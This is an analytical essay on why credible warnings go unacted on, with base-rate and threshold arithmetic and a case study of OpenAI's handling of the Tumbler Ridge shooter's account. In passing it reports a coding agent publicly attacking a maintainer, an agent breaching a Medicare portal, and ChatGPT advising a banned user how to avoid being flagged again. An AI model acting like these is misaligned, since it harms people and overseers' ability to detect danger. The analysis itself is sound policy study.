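# Why credible warnings about AI go unacted on, and how escalation rules could help

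## What an escalation failure is

In June 2025, an automated review system at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, flagged a user's descriptions of gun violence. About a dozen employees debated calling the police, but the company banned the account instead. Castanet reported this in *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, citing a Wall Street Journal report. The following February, according to police, the same user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia.

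Banks, hospitals, drug companies, space agencies, intelligence services and now AI developers have all had cases in which somebody noticed a danger and little or nothing came of it. Everyday descriptions of these cases, such as "they ignored the warnings", cover several different things, so the terms need defining first.

A signal is any observation suggesting that harm may follow, such as a flagged conversation, a tester's doubt or an odd entry in a log. A credible signal is one that an informed person, knowing only what people knew at the time, would think worth investigating. This is a fairly low standard, well short of proof. Escalation means passing a signal to someone with more authority to act, inside or outside the organisation. An escalation failure occurs when a credible signal does not reach anyone able to act, or reaches them and gets no considered decision.

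Barings, the British merchant bank, shows why the definition needs its second half. In mid-1994 an internal audit found that Nick Leeson ran both trading and the back office at the bank's Singapore futures business, and recommended separating the two roles. The chief executive of the investment bank, the finance director and the chief operating officer all saw the report. The roles were still combined in February 1995, when unauthorised trading losses of about $1 billion bankrupted the bank (Choo, 2008, *Organizational disasters*). By contrast, an executive who reads a warning, weighs it and decides for stated reasons to do nothing may be making a bad decision, but that is not an escalation failure, and better reporting channels would not fix it.

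Organisations write two kinds of rule to force escalation. The first sets a threshold, the level of evidence or severity at which escalation is required, and someone has to judge whether a signal meets it. According to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*, OpenAI's threshold for referring a user to the police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The second names a trigger, an event that requires escalation without further judgement. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the World Health Organization's regulations, under which a country must report any occurrence of smallpox, however few the cases.

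Rules of either sort can produce false alarms (escalations when no harm was coming) and misses (cases where harm was coming but no escalation took place). Misses and escalation failures overlap only partly. Harm can arrive with no credible signal beforehand, which is a miss but nobody's fault. A manager can also dismiss a sound report about a danger that never materialises, which is an escalation failure but not a miss. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Gomez and colleagues describe one at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 1.5 million tokens that programs use to log in. A near miss is also a signal, and often a better one than a tester's hunch, because part of the accident has already happened.

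### Seven stages

A warning that needs action from outside the organisation has to get through seven stages:

1. Someone notices the signal, or a monitoring system flags it.
2. Someone reviews it.
3. Someone judges it serious.
4. Someone with authority decides what to do.
5. Someone tells an outside body, such as a police force or a regulator.
6. That body takes the warning in, meaning that it reaches a person there who understands it.
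7. That body acts.

Choo's cases show that warnings can fail in different ways. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote to several colleagues that Bin Laden might be trying to send students to the United States for aviation training, but the memo did not fit the general belief in US intelligence that an attack would come overseas. Merck misjudged how serious a warning was. A trial published in 2000 found heart attacks or strokes four times as common among patients on its painkiller Vioxx as among patients on naproxen, a competing drug, and the company attributed the difference to a protective effect of naproxen. During the last flight of the space shuttle Columbia, staff asked three times for images of the wing that a piece of foam had struck at launch. Managers cancelled all three requests, partly because the requests had not come through the proper channels and partly because the managers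 did not believe that foam could be a critical threat.

The arithmetic of a chain like this is simple and discouraging. If *p*₁ is the share of good warnings that pass the first stage, *p*₂ the share of those that pass the next, and so on, then the share that gets all the way through is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₇.

Suppose each stage passes 90% of good warnings, independently of the others. Then *P* = 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48. Slightly more than half of the good warnings disappear, although no stage does its job badly. The 90% is an assumption chosen for illustration, and other values give the following:

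| Good warnings passed at each stage | Share that gets a decision inside the organisation (four stages) | Share that leads to outside action (seven stages) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 21% |
| 90% | 66% | 48% |
| 95% | 81% | 70% |
| 99% | 96% | 93% |

If each of the seven stages passes 90% of good warnings, 48% get through the whole chain, and making one stage perfect raises that only to 53%. To get 90% through, every stage would have to pass about 98.5%. Improving one stage helps much more when that stage is far worse than the rest. With six stages at 90% and one at 50%, only 27% of good warnings get through, and raising the weak stage to 90% nearly doubles that. An organisation therefore gains a lot from finding out which stage stops most of its warnings.

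Treating the stages as independent is a simplification. It assumes that a warning that has passed review is no more likely than any other to pass the next stage, but real warnings differ in how clear they are. If half of all good warnings are clear-cut and pass each stage 99% of the time, while the other half are ambiguous and pass 81% of the time, the average pass rate is still 90%, but 58% now get through every stage, and almost all of those lost are ambiguous. Dependence between stages can also reduce the number that get through. A reviewer who knows that a manager will look again may check less carefully, and the manager may assume that the reviewer has already checked. Some warnings also skip stages. An employee can go straight to a regulator, and a developer that can fix its own product doesn't need outside action, so the four-stage column is the relevant one for some dangers.

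### Four kinds of warning about AI

Where a warning is likely to stop depends a good deal on its subject. A warning about a user concerns what a person seems to be planning, as the Tumbler Ridge flag did. In another case, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected a Chinese-linked group using its coding tool for espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries, and disrupted the campaign. In such cases the developer has the conversations but typically knows little else about the person.

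A warning about a product's behaviour concerns what a system does, or may do once released, across many users. Gomez and colleagues cite the chatbot Grok's image generator, which at its peak produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. Some warnings concern a standing condition, meaning a continuing low-level harm spread over many people, with no single event to report. For example, OpenAI has disclosed that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking.

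Other warnings are about something an AI system has already done. In one incident, a coding agent (an AI system that does programming tasks by itself) researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its proposed change. In another, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it for months. These warnings require no forecast, and the argument tends to be about whom the developer must tell and how soon. Some laws set a reporting deadline, which is the time allowed between learning of an event and telling a named outside body.

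Finally, some warnings are about AI in general, for instance that future systems may escape human control. People usually give these warnings directly to governments and the public, so the early stages of the chain hardly matter. The warnings are most likely to fail at the end of the chain, because no particular event has occurred and often no particular official has a duty to reply.

Gomez and colleagues argue that, for most types of AI incident, developers are almost the only people who can see the hazard before it causes harm, but have the least institutional incentive to report it. They call this detection asymmetry. It most affects warnings about users, products and the actions of AI systems. It affects general warnings less, because people outside the companies can make them from published evidence.

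### Pearl Harbor and the problem of noise

Much of the thinking about failed warnings goes back to Roberta Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, an American research institute. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), she examined why the United States was unprepared for the Japanese attack in 1941 despite having so many warnings. American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes, and Wohlstetter concluded that the country had never before had so complete an intelligence picture of an enemy (quoted in The New York Sun, *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst*).

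Her explanation was that the telling signals arrived among many irrelevant and contradictory ones, which she called noise. Bureaucracy slowed some of the signals, secrecy kept others from people who could have used them, and nobody at the centre put them all together. The relevant signals are easy to pick out after the event, but beforehand a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings", a line of hers that the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight* quotes.

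Noise probably doesn't fully explain the failure to anticipate the attack on Pearl Harbor. The CIA's *Pearl Harbor Estimating* puts more weight on national stereotypes and wishful thinking, including the belief that Japan could not seriously harm the United States and knew it. People who hold such a belief will misread even a clear signal. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) describes how analysts misinterpreted the Japanese fleet's radio silence, which carried considerable information according to the paper's model. Filtering out irrelevant messages would not have prevented that mistake.

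In a foreword to Wohlstetter's book, excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that surprise includes dangers everyone assumes somebody else is looking after, procrastination, and decisions that internal disagreement drags out. It also includes people's inability to rise to the occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", by which time it is usually too late. All of this could happen in a company with excellent monitoring, because none of it requires a shortage of information.

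### Turner's incubation period

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, studied the same problem in industrial and public accidents. *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) examined the public inquiries into three major disasters, and his later book drew on 84 accident reports that the British government had published over eleven years. Turner's central idea was the incubation period. An organisation starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and precautions to match. During the incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, but nobody notices them or understands what they mean. This can go on for years, until a precipitating event exposes what has built up and the disaster begins. Rescue and then an inquiry follow, and the organisation revises its beliefs.

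*Barry Turner* (Bills et al., 2023) sets out the four reasons Turner gave for events going unnoticed. People hold rigid assumptions, which lead them to dismiss complaints from outsiders or to fix on a "decoy", a lesser problem that hides a bigger one. Information gets lost in complicated situations. Precautions lapse without comment, sometimes because the regulations are out of date or unknown to the people they bind. And people are reluctant to fear the worst. Turner also thought power played a part, since strong organisations can define what counts as a hazard.

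Turner's account is narrower than the idea of an escalation failure. Its incubating events are ones that people miss or misread. If people had recognised a warning and the only failure was a poor response to it, Turner tended to call the result an accident, not a disaster. The Barings audit and the three Columbia requests show that recognised warnings fail too, so Turner's reasons explain why warnings get lost in the early stages better than why they get lost after somebody in authority has the report.

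### Hindsight and selection

Almost all of this evidence comes from looking backwards, which distorts it in two ways. One is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more likely once it has happened. In a 2022 experiment reported in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants put the probability of the actual outcome at 61% on average when told to judge in hindsight, and at 50% when told to judge in foresight. Those who judged in hindsight first lowered their estimates from 59% to 49% when then asked to judge in foresight, so people seem able to disregard a known outcome if someone makes them try.

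Hindsight bias also affects different judgements differently. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (2021), participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning them than before, but their memory of what they had expected still shifted towards what had happened. Because memory shifts in this way, anyone reconstructing a case has reason to trust a dated email over an interview given after the disaster.

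The other distortion is selection bias, which good intentions do less to prevent. Inquiries start from a disaster and work back to the warnings before it, and they rarely count similar warnings that were not followed by one. The sociologist Charles Perrow, quoted by Bills and colleagues, called accident investigations "left censored" because they examine only the systems that failed, and not those with the same characteristics that didn't. Turner's 84 reports and Choo's cases have this limitation. If an inquiry finds five neglected memos, those memos alone don't show whether the organisation received five like them that year or five thousand. If it was five thousand, the neglect looks far more excusable, and a rule that sent every such memo to the chief executive would have been unworkable. Successful escalations are also missing from the record, because averted disasters seldom lead to inquiries.

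It is therefore fair to judge how people handled a warning by what they knew and decided at the time. Wohlstetter's *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* (1965) asks nearly the same question of two crises, "what we knew or what we could have known" before each. Answering it means establishing what evidence existed on a given date, who held it, and what the person with authority decided and why. Almost anything looks knowable after a disaster, so "could have known" needs a limit. Under the definition of a credible signal, that limit is whether an informed person would have looked further. A company that looked further, found little and stood down may pass this test even though a disaster followed. Leaving the same report unread would be a failure whether or not anything went wrong.

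## Rare threats, false alarms and where to set the threshold

It is easier to judge whether a neglected memo deserved action when we know how many similar memos led nowhere. That number depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the danger is among everyone being monitored. Because very few chatbot users are planning a violent attack, most alarms about such plans are false even when the detector is extremely good.

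### Base rates

Consider an invented example in which a chatbot has 1.2 billion users and 1 in 10 million of them, or 120 people, are planning an attack. An automated detector catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of everyone else. It therefore flags 108 planners and about 120,000 people who are planning nothing. Only roughly 1 in 1,100 flags points to an actual planner, and the detector still misses 12 planners.

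Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, works out the same limit for the tools that American courts use to predict whether a defendant released before trial will be arrested for a violent crime. The result turns on the likelihood ratio, LR, which is the share of dangerous people whom the tool flags divided by the share of harmless people whom it flags. If the base rate is *π*, then

share of flags that are correct = LR × *π* / (LR × *π* + 1 − *π*).

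For half the flags to be correct, LR has to be at least (1 − *π*)/*π*. At a base rate of 3% that is about 32, and Pollanen estimates that current court tools reach somewhere between 2 and 6. The imaginary chatbot detector's ratio of 9,000 is far higher, but it would need nearly 10 million for half its flags to be correct. The bound applies to both human judgement and software. Pollanen also proves that rescaling a tool's risk scores cannot help, because the same people end up above the cut-off. A higher ratio requires a better detector or more information about the person.

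The same detector would do well on a more common problem. OpenAI reports that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, which is 7,000 times the base rate in the example. If the detector looked for those signs with the same error rates, 86% of its flags would be right. Because the share of correct flags depends on how common the problem is, *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) projects that share for three crisis detectors at different frequencies of crisis messages.

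A single accuracy score can hide a high rate of false alarms. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested how well language models spot insider threats at a simulated company. DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both scored 0.80 on F1, a standard measure that combines the share of verdicts that are correct with the share of real cases caught. But DeepSeek had a false-positive rate of 2.1% on ordinary behaviour and escalated three people. Llama's rate was 81.3%, and it escalated forty-one.

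### Adding human review

The usual remedy is to have a person review each flag. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that automated systems may detect a possible concern without fully capturing intent or nuance. According to *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), the European Union's highest court also relies partly on human reviewers to control false positives when governments screen air passengers by algorithm.

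Suppose the reviewers in the example keep 80% of the true cases and only 1% of the false ones. That leaves about 86 planners and 1,200 other people, which raises the share of real cases from 0.09% to 6.7%. Anyone who receives these cases will still find nothing in about fourteen out of fifteen. The reviewers also dismiss 22 planners whom the detector had caught, which brings the total missed to 34.

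The answer is very sensitive to the base rate, which nobody knows for a chatbot's users. Keeping the detector and the reviewers the same and changing only the base rate gives:

| Assumed base rate | People planning an attack | Share of flags that are real | Share still real after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 12 | 0.009% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10 million | 120 | 0.09% | 6.7% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,200 | 0.9% | 42% |
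| 1 in 100,000 | 12,000 | 8.3% | 88% |

The assumption that reviewers keep only 1% of false cases is probably generous. The 120,000 false flags come from the harmless users whose conversations looked most like planning to a good detector, and many of them will look that way to a person reading the same text. If reviewers keep 5% instead, the share of kept cases that are real falls from 6.7% to 1.4%.

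### A cost rule for the threshold

Whether 6.7% is high enough to justify telling the police depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Let *p* be the probability that harm is coming, *C* the cost of a false alarm, and *L* the harm that a justified alarm would avert. Escalating costs *C* if no harm was coming, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Staying silent gives up *L* if harm was coming, so its expected cost is *pL*. Escalating is better when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

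*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If *L* is a thousand times *C*, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A threshold of 50% is right only if *L* equals *C*. A reviewer who wants to be more than 50% sure before calling the police is therefore treating an unnecessary visit as just as bad as the harm a justified call would prevent. Hardly anyone, on reflection, would defend that for a possible mass shooting.

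If *L* is a thousand times *C*, the raw flags in the example fall just short of the threshold (0.09% against 0.1%), so sending them all straight to the police would be a mistake. The reviewed cases are well above it, and referring all 1,286 would be worthwhile even if *L* were only about 14 times *C*.

The rule applies to each case separately, so the average across all referrals can mislead. Suppose a stricter setting of the detector catches 60% of planners and wrongly flags 1 user in 100,000. After the same review, about 58 real cases and 120 false ones remain, so 32% of referrals are right, compared with 6.7% at the looser setting. But the looser setting finds 29 more planners and produces 1,080 more false alarms, so the extra cases have an average probability of 2.6% of being real. If *L* is a thousand times *C*, they are well worth escalating. If *L* is only 30 times *C*, the threshold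 rises to 3.2% and the stricter setting is better. A company that judges its procedure by the share of referrals that are right will tend to choose the stricter setting in both situations.

The rule also gives different thresholds for different responses, because *C* depends on the response. A second look by a colleague takes half an hour, while an arrest can lead to someone losing their job. Pollanen cites work by Stevenson and Mayson that weighed the harms and benefits of detaining defendants before trial and found that detention is justified only when the probability of violence is substantially above 50%. That is consistent with a threshold of 0.1% for a phone call about a possible massacre, because detention does far more harm than a call and typically prevents a much less serious offence.

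### What the rule leaves out

The formula depends on *C* and *L*, which are both hard to estimate. According to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, OpenAI has argued internally that over-enforcement also does harm, particularly by distressing young people and their families when police turn up unannounced. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research by Marks, who warned that automated suicide detection on social media can lead to confrontations with police or unnecessary involuntary hospital stays. The paper recommends that companies send cases of self-harm to crisis services instead of the police. Doing so would lower *C* and may well raise *L*.

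Even users who are never flagged lose some privacy when a company scans conversations and may pass them to the state. *C* omits this loss because it counts only the cost of each false alarm. Users may also start hiding what they think. Cheon and colleagues point to evidence that fear of coercive intervention can lead patients to conceal suicidal thoughts from clinicians. If chatbot users react in the same way, a lower threshold would leave the detector with fewer signals, and a conversation might have helped some of the people who hid their thoughts. The size of this effect among chatbot users is unclear, and it could be small, since many people already write to chatbots with little thought about who else might read the text.

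False alarms also affect some groups more than others. Pollanen found that COMPAS, a widely used court tool, wrongly flagged 14.2% of Black defendants in Broward County, Florida, as high risk for violence, compared with 4.9% of white defendants. Pollanen attributes the gap to heavier policing, which gives people more recorded risk factors even when they will never commit a violent crime. Chatbot users who write about violence for harmless reasons, such as crime novelists or people working through their anger, could be wrongly flagged in a similar way.

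*L* is the harm that a report would avert, which is less than the harm of the attack. If the police can stop only one in ten of the attacks they hear about, *L* falls to a tenth and the threshold rises from about 0.1% to about 1%. Financial Express' *The chatbot killer* reports that before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, officers had visited the shooter's home several times over mental-health concerns and had once temporarily removed firearms from it. One more report might have changed nothing, or its detailed descriptions of gun violence, added to what the police already knew, might have led them to act differently. There is also little evidence from which to estimate how often reports help. Mother Jones' *The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence* (2026) says that only a few attacks of this kind have occurred, although threat-assessment specialists describe a growing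 number of high-risk cases.

Successful interventions add little to that record, because no one can observe what would have happened without them. After a woman told Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun, Anthropic contacted authorities in Florida, who arrested her in September 2026 on a charge of making written threats. Cheon and colleagues use this case and Tumbler Ridge to illustrate the two sides of the dilemma that AI companies face. The arrest does not show whether she would have carried out an attack. Cases in which a company does not intervene are somewhat easier to judge, since an attack may follow, but years can pass without one and the person may still have been dangerous.

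Finally, no reviewer has a reliable value for *p*. Companies use verbal standards instead, such as OpenAI's requirement at the time of the Tumbler Ridge flag that a risk be credible and imminent. These standards can be much stricter than the cost rule. Requiring imminence excludes a user who has obtained a weapon but mentioned no date, however likely the attack. Cheon and colleagues would therefore allow an exception where the means and preparations are concrete and a person has confirmed that the user intends to attack and could realistically do so. They read 27 public documents from six American AI companies and found that none disclosed the specific facts that decide a referral, so outsiders cannot tell what probability any company's standard requires in practice.

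### Review capacity

Reviewing the 120,000 flags in the example takes 60,000 hours at half an hour each. A full-time employee works about 1,800 hours a year, so the company needs about 33 reviewers if the flags arrive over a year. If the detector produces that many every month, the company needs about 400.

A company with more than a billion users can afford this. Reviewers spend about 700 hours, or less than five months of one person's work, for each real planner whose case they pass on, which is very little compared with the harm of a mass shooting. But half an hour per case may be too short. A reviewer who has to read weeks of conversation, work out whether it is fiction and try to find out where the user lives could easily spend several hours, and the number of staff needed would rise in proportion.

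A small shortage of reviewers can cause long delays. With 30 reviewers instead of 33, the team gets through 108,000 flags in the year and 12,000 pile up. If the team reviews flags in the order they arrive, a new flag at the end of the year waits about 40 days before anyone opens it. If a user had named a date two weeks away, that date would arrive before anyone read the flag. Even a team with just enough staff for the average load will fall behind at times, because flags arrive unevenly and a widely reported shooting probably sets off a burst of them.

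Sorting the queue by urgency helps, but the detector has to do the sorting, and it is worst at judging intent. If reviewers have time for only the top 60,000 flags, the score of the 60,000th becomes the real threshold, though nobody chose it and the written policy sets a lower one. Nobody has checked which flags below the 60,000th are missed threats and which are false alarms, and the company's statistics on reviewed cases will not include them.

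OpenAI's full-time employees review all flagged content from teenagers before the company notifies a parent, and the aim is to do so within an hour of the prompt, the company's head of youth and families told Engadget. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* describes a test by Common Sense Media, a child safety group, which linked a dozen teen accounts to parent accounts and spent up to an hour sending ChatGPT messages about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. No alert reached the parent accounts. OpenAI replied that the system may need a few hours after accounts are linked before it can send alerts, and that a technical fault may also have caused a delay. The test doesn't show whether slow review was the reason the alerts failed to arrive.

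### Overload at the receiving end

Hiring more reviewers at the developer doesn't add staff at the police force or agency that receives the reports. The clearest evidence comes from reports of child sexual abuse material. American law requires online services to report apparent material of this kind to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearing house. Knowing about the material triggers the duty, whether or not anyone is in immediate danger.

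OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for January to June 2026, or about 700 a day. That is 69% more than the 75,027 OpenAI gave for the same months of 2025. These figures overstate the number of offenders, because the company may file several reports about the same user or image, and the total includes follow-up reports on the worst cases. NCMEC reviews the reports and sends them to law enforcement agencies, which also receive reports that began with other companies.

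According to Cheon and colleagues, a 2024 study of the system by Grossman and colleagues documented poor-quality reports and overloaded police. The base rate explains less of the problem here than it does for planned attacks. Reports are usually based on material someone has already found, not on a forecast, so a much larger share of them may be correct. Police can still have more correct reports than they can investigate. Poor reports make this worse, because an officer has to open a report to discover that it lacks the details needed to identify anyone.

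Overload also changes the cost rule. A false alarm takes an hour of an investigator's time and causes some distress to the person reported. If the investigator has a full queue, it also delays every report behind it, including some about children who are being abused at that moment. *C* therefore rises with the total number of reports, including those from other companies, so a threshold that makes sense for one developer may be too low if every developer adopts it.

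Reports of planned violence are far fewer. OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), and these were presumably spread over many police forces. A local force that receives one such referral a year is more likely to struggle because nobody there has handled one before than because it has a backlog.

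### Tornado warnings and the cry-wolf effect

Recipients with plenty of time may still stop paying attention if most alarms prove false. People often cite this cry-wolf effect as a reason to keep thresholds high. Researchers have studied it for tornado warnings in the United States, about three-quarters of which are false alarms.

The main evidence for the effect comes from tornado deaths and injuries. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, ran a regression on casualties from 1986 onwards to test whether tornadoes do more harm in places with more false alarms. They found strong statistical evidence that a higher recent local false-alarm rate increases both deaths and injuries. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* links this effect to the severe 2011 season, when almost 80% of warnings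 in Birmingham, Alabama, were false. A forecaster named Spann told the paper there was "no doubt in my mind" that the high rate had killed people. The article describes forecasters accepting more missed storms and shorter notice in return for fewer false alarms, the same trade-off as in the stricter detector setting.

Surveys of residents mostly point the other way. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) compared four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States with official records for each county. People thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their beliefs about the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate where they lived. Neither the actual rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Those who believed false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. An earlier survey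 also found that a county's actual rate did not predict what people believed about it, but found that the actual rate did predict how they responded.

Each study design has a weakness. Survey answers about sheltering may not match what people do when a siren sounds at night. Casualty counts measure the outcome that matters, but counties with many false alarms may differ from others in ways that a regression doesn't fully capture. The simplest version of the cry-wolf story is also doubtful, given the finding that residents don't know their local false alarm rate, because people can hardly react to a rate they have wrong. False alarms may instead affect behavior through memorable individual episodes, or through local broadcasters and officials who do know the record. False alarms probably do make people less responsive in some places, but the evidence is too mixed to justify keeping thresholds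 high for that reason alone.

The tornado findings may also understate the risk for warnings about AI users. A resident hears a siren a few times a year and often never learns whether a tornado formed nearby. A company reviewer or police analyst sees flags from the same source every day and knows how most of them turned out, so they can learn much more easily that the source is usually wrong. Tornado warnings are also right more often, about one time in four, compared with one in fifteen for the reviewed cases in the example and one in 1,100 for the raw flags. The effect on professionals could well be larger than the tornado studies measured.

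## OpenAI's decision not to call the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's reviewers read the conversations of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge. They had a verbal standard for judging the case but no figure for the probability of an attack, and colleagues disagreed about whether the case met the standard. OpenAI has since described the decision in letters and statements, the Wall Street Journal has reported on it using sources inside the company, and victims' lawyers have made allegations that they have yet to prove in court. These accounts agree on most of the events but differ on why OpenAI did not call the police.

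### From the flag to the shooting

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version in a letter to Canada's AI minister sixteen days after the shooting. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether to refer the case to the police. They decided she had broken the policies, and OpenAI banned the account, but they did not find "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral.

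O'Leary did not mention the disagreement among staff that the Journal had reported a few days earlier. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises the Journal's article, the user described gun violence over several days and about a dozen employees discussed the posts. Some of them urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but management decided against it. Mother Jones says OpenAI later confirmed this sequence. Public accounts sometimes confuse the employees who discussed the posts with those who wanted to call the police. In CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026), for example, the mother of a badly injured girl says that 12 employees argued for calling the police. The Journal's figure was for everyone who took part in the discussion, and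 it is not clear how many of them wanted to call.

It is hard for outsiders to judge how alarming the conversations were, because the logs have been under seal. Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, write that OpenAI's systems flagged the conversations multiple times that month. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*, citing Mother Jones, says OpenAI banned the account over a discussion of an attack on a famous real shopping mall. If both reports are right, the reviewers had multiple flags and at least one identifiable place that had been discussed as the site of an attack.

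After the ban, she soon moved to a second ChatGPT account, where the chatbot advised her on how to avoid being flagged again, according to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped "sadistic" school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026). OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it did not detect her. O'Leary wrote that the company found the second account only after the shooter's name became public. Mother Jones reviewed material from her chat history and found repeated conversations about building and using firearms between June 2025 and February 2026, as well as violent fantasies about mass shootings. Much of the evidence that she was preparing something was therefore in an account that OpenAI had not linked to her.

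On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. At least 25 other people were injured. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force, after the attack. The public learned of the June decision from the Journal eleven days after the shooting.

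In lawsuits quoted in Global News' *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI*, the plaintiffs allege that the safety team urged leaders to notify the RCMP and that the leaders refused because a warning would set a precedent. OpenAI would then, they say, have had to report every user it found planning violence, which would have required a dedicated team and shown the public how many such users there were. This alleged motive is an inference about what executives were thinking, and nothing published so far proves it. The internal documents might settle the matter, and *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports that a later group of plaintiffs is demanding all of those that concern the decision.

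The leaders' motive also affects what kind of failure this was. If they weighed the conversations and honestly applied the threshold, they considered the warning properly, and the main fault was in the threshold. If they were mostly worried about setting a precedent, nobody with authority properly considered the danger.

### What "credible and imminent" required

OpenAI has not published the detailed criteria it used in June 2025, but O'Leary described how they later changed. Reviewers now take into account that a user "may not discuss the target, means, and timing" of an attack in a conversation. This implies that the earlier reviewers expected to find those details in the text.

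The reviewers were arguably right that an attack was not imminent, because it came nearly eight months later. Under the rule, even a reviewer who knew when the attack would happen would not have called the police in June. Requiring imminence makes sense when staff discover a threat days before an attack, but it works badly for a plan that develops over months, particularly when the company also bans the user. The ban ends the conversations in which the user might later have mentioned a date or a weapon, and without a referral nobody else starts monitoring them.

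O'Leary wrote in the February letter that OpenAI had loosened its criteria "several months ago", with advice from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. That would put the change before the shooting, although the letter itself is sometimes described as the point when the criteria changed. She also wrote that OpenAI would refer the banned account to the police if it discovered it today. She did not say whether anyone had reviewed the accounts banned under the old criteria. If the looser criteria were already in use by late 2025, such a review could have led OpenAI to refer this case to the RCMP while there was still time to act. The review need not have been large, since few other cases are likely to have caused as much internal argument.

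O'Leary's assurance about what OpenAI would do today deserves some scepticism because she gave it after the shooting. The employees who wanted to call the police in June 2025 did not know how the case would end, so their reaction is better evidence that the signal was credible.

Her letter made new commitments that OpenAI would set up direct points of contact with Canadian police, improve its detection of banned users who come back, and periodically reassess the thresholds in its automated systems. In April 2026 OpenAI said that trained staff assess each flagged conversation in context, and that a small number of serious cases go on to a deeper investigation using structured criteria. It still notifies the police only of an "imminent and credible" risk. So OpenAI has hardly changed the wording of its standard, but it has loosened what evidence reviewers will accept as meeting it.

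### The meeting about ten cases

In the summer of 2025, staff from OpenAI's investigations, operations, product policy and legal teams met to work out when the company should go to the police, using about ten real cases, according to a 2026 Journal report summarised by Mint. At the time, OpenAI was referring roughly 15 to 30 cases a year. The investigators wanted to refer far more, but the legal team argued for giving users more privacy, reportedly echoing views that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had expressed internally.

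In one of the cases, OpenAI had contacted law enforcement about a Tennessee high-school student who seemed to be preparing an attack on a school with ChatGPT's help. Employees also debated the case of a Texas teenager who role-played a shooting at his own school for hours at a time and uploaded pictures of himself holding a gun and a map of the school. Leaders decided not to contact the authorities, and employees know of no violence by him since.

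From what is public, the Texas decision is harder to defend than the Tumbler Ridge one. The teenager had named a target and shown what looked like a weapon, but he had not given a date and he presented the whole thing as fantasy. OpenAI seems to have put great weight on those last two facts. Nothing has happened since, but that doesn't show the decision was right, because most teenagers who write such things never attack anyone, and even a bad decision not to report them would usually be followed by no attack.

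The Tumbler Ridge shooting also does not prove, on its own, that the investigators were right. They wanted many more referrals, and the outcomes of most of those cases are unknown. The public has heard about one case because of a massacre and about a few others because someone talked to a newspaper. Following up all ten cases from the meeting would test the two positions more fairly, if OpenAI were willing to do it.

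### More than 200 referrals in a quarter

On 30 October 2026, in *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. That is more than 800 a year, at least 27 times the top of the earlier range and 53 times the bottom. The comparison is rough, because the old figure comes from unnamed insiders and OpenAI may count differently. But different counting is unlikely to explain such a large gap, and ChatGPT's user base has grown far less than 27-fold. OpenAI must be referring kinds of cases that it previously did not, or finding many more cases, or both.

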